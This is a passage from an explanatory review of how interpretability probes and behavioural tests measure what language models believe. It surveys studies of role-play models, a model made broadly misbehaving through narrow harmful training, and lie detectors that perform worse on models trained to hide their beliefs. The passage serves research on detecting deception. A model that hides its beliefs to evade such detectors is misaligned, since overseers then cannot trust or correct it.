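This study leaves some alternatives to truth untested. The researchers discarded questions that the model normally answers wrongly, so "true" and "what the model normally believes" always had the same label. *Believe It or Not* (2025) separates them by giving models false facts, through training or in the prompt. Truth probes then tended to score the false facts as true, which suggests that the probes track what the model accepts rather than what is true. This can be an advantage when comparing concepts. The role-play questions also can't fully separate truth from popular belief, because most people today reject a flat earth too.

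### Probe scores and behavior side by side

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, used claims that people once believed but that are now known to be false, such as that light travels through an aether. They wanted to know whether a model that plays Darwin also comes to represent such claims as true. Raw probe scores are not comparable between versions of a model, so they rescaled each score y as

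(y − F)/(T − F),

where F and T are the average scores of ordinary false and true statements. This is the formula for correcting a self-rating with two vignettes, with the ordinary statements as the anchors, so an average false statement scores 0 and an average true one scores 1.

To test behavior, they made the model assert a claim, replied "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", and counted how often the model stood by the claim.

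| How the researchers trained the model | Rise in rescaled score | Stood by the claim |
|---|---|---|
| On answers in character | 0.05 | 14% |
| On a written description of the character's outlook, then on self-descriptions | 0.12 | 62% |
| On narrow harmful data that made it misbehave broadly | 0.28 | 56% |

*Results for Llama 3.3 70B in the study by Sturgeon and colleagues*

The last row involves different false claims, including denials of historical atrocities, so the comparison is rough. Still, the last two models behave similarly, although the probe score rose more than twice as much for one as for the other. The model trained on in-character answers played its part fluently but usually gave up the claim when challenged. A researcher who looked only at its first answers would have overestimated its commitment to the claim.

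Within the role-playing models, a statement's probe score also helped predict whether the model would defend it. The correlation was only 0.21, so the two measures support each other, but neither can replace the other.

### What each kind of evidence is good for

Behavioral tests can be given to people as well as to models, including models whose internals are secret. A probe of a model's internal variables can't be fitted to a person, so only its labels carry information about the human concept. If none of the labelled messages is sarcastic, a deception probe may flag any message that would be misleading if taken literally, and this error won't show up until someone tests the probe on sarcastic messages.

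The main argument for probes is that they might expose a model that hides what it believes, which its answers alone may not. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested this in *Did you lie?* with 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs. They compared two kinds of probe, a classifier based on output probabilities, and a judge that read the model's written reasoning. When a prompt led models to lie, all four methods worked better on more capable models. On the 13 trained models, every method except the judge did much worse. The judge's balanced accuracy was 0.82, where 0.5 is chance, but it had an advantage because the researchers had used the written reasoning to verify that the models held the beliefs. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current lie detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

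A probe can also find information that the model doesn't use. Ying and colleagues shifted the activations of Llama 3.1 8B along several truth directions while it answered factual questions. Directions specific to one kind of truth raised the log-probability of correct answers relative to wrong ones by 0.05 on average, while the general direction, the one best suited to detecting falsehoods of every kind, lowered it by 0.07. The effects are small, but they suggest that the general direction may contribute little to the model's answers.

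A researcher who finds a direction for deception should therefore shift the activations along it and ask the model about the five messages again. If the model becomes less likely to call the plain lie deceptive but judges the white lie as before, the two judgments probably depend on different variables, even if the model's original answers about both lies matched people's.
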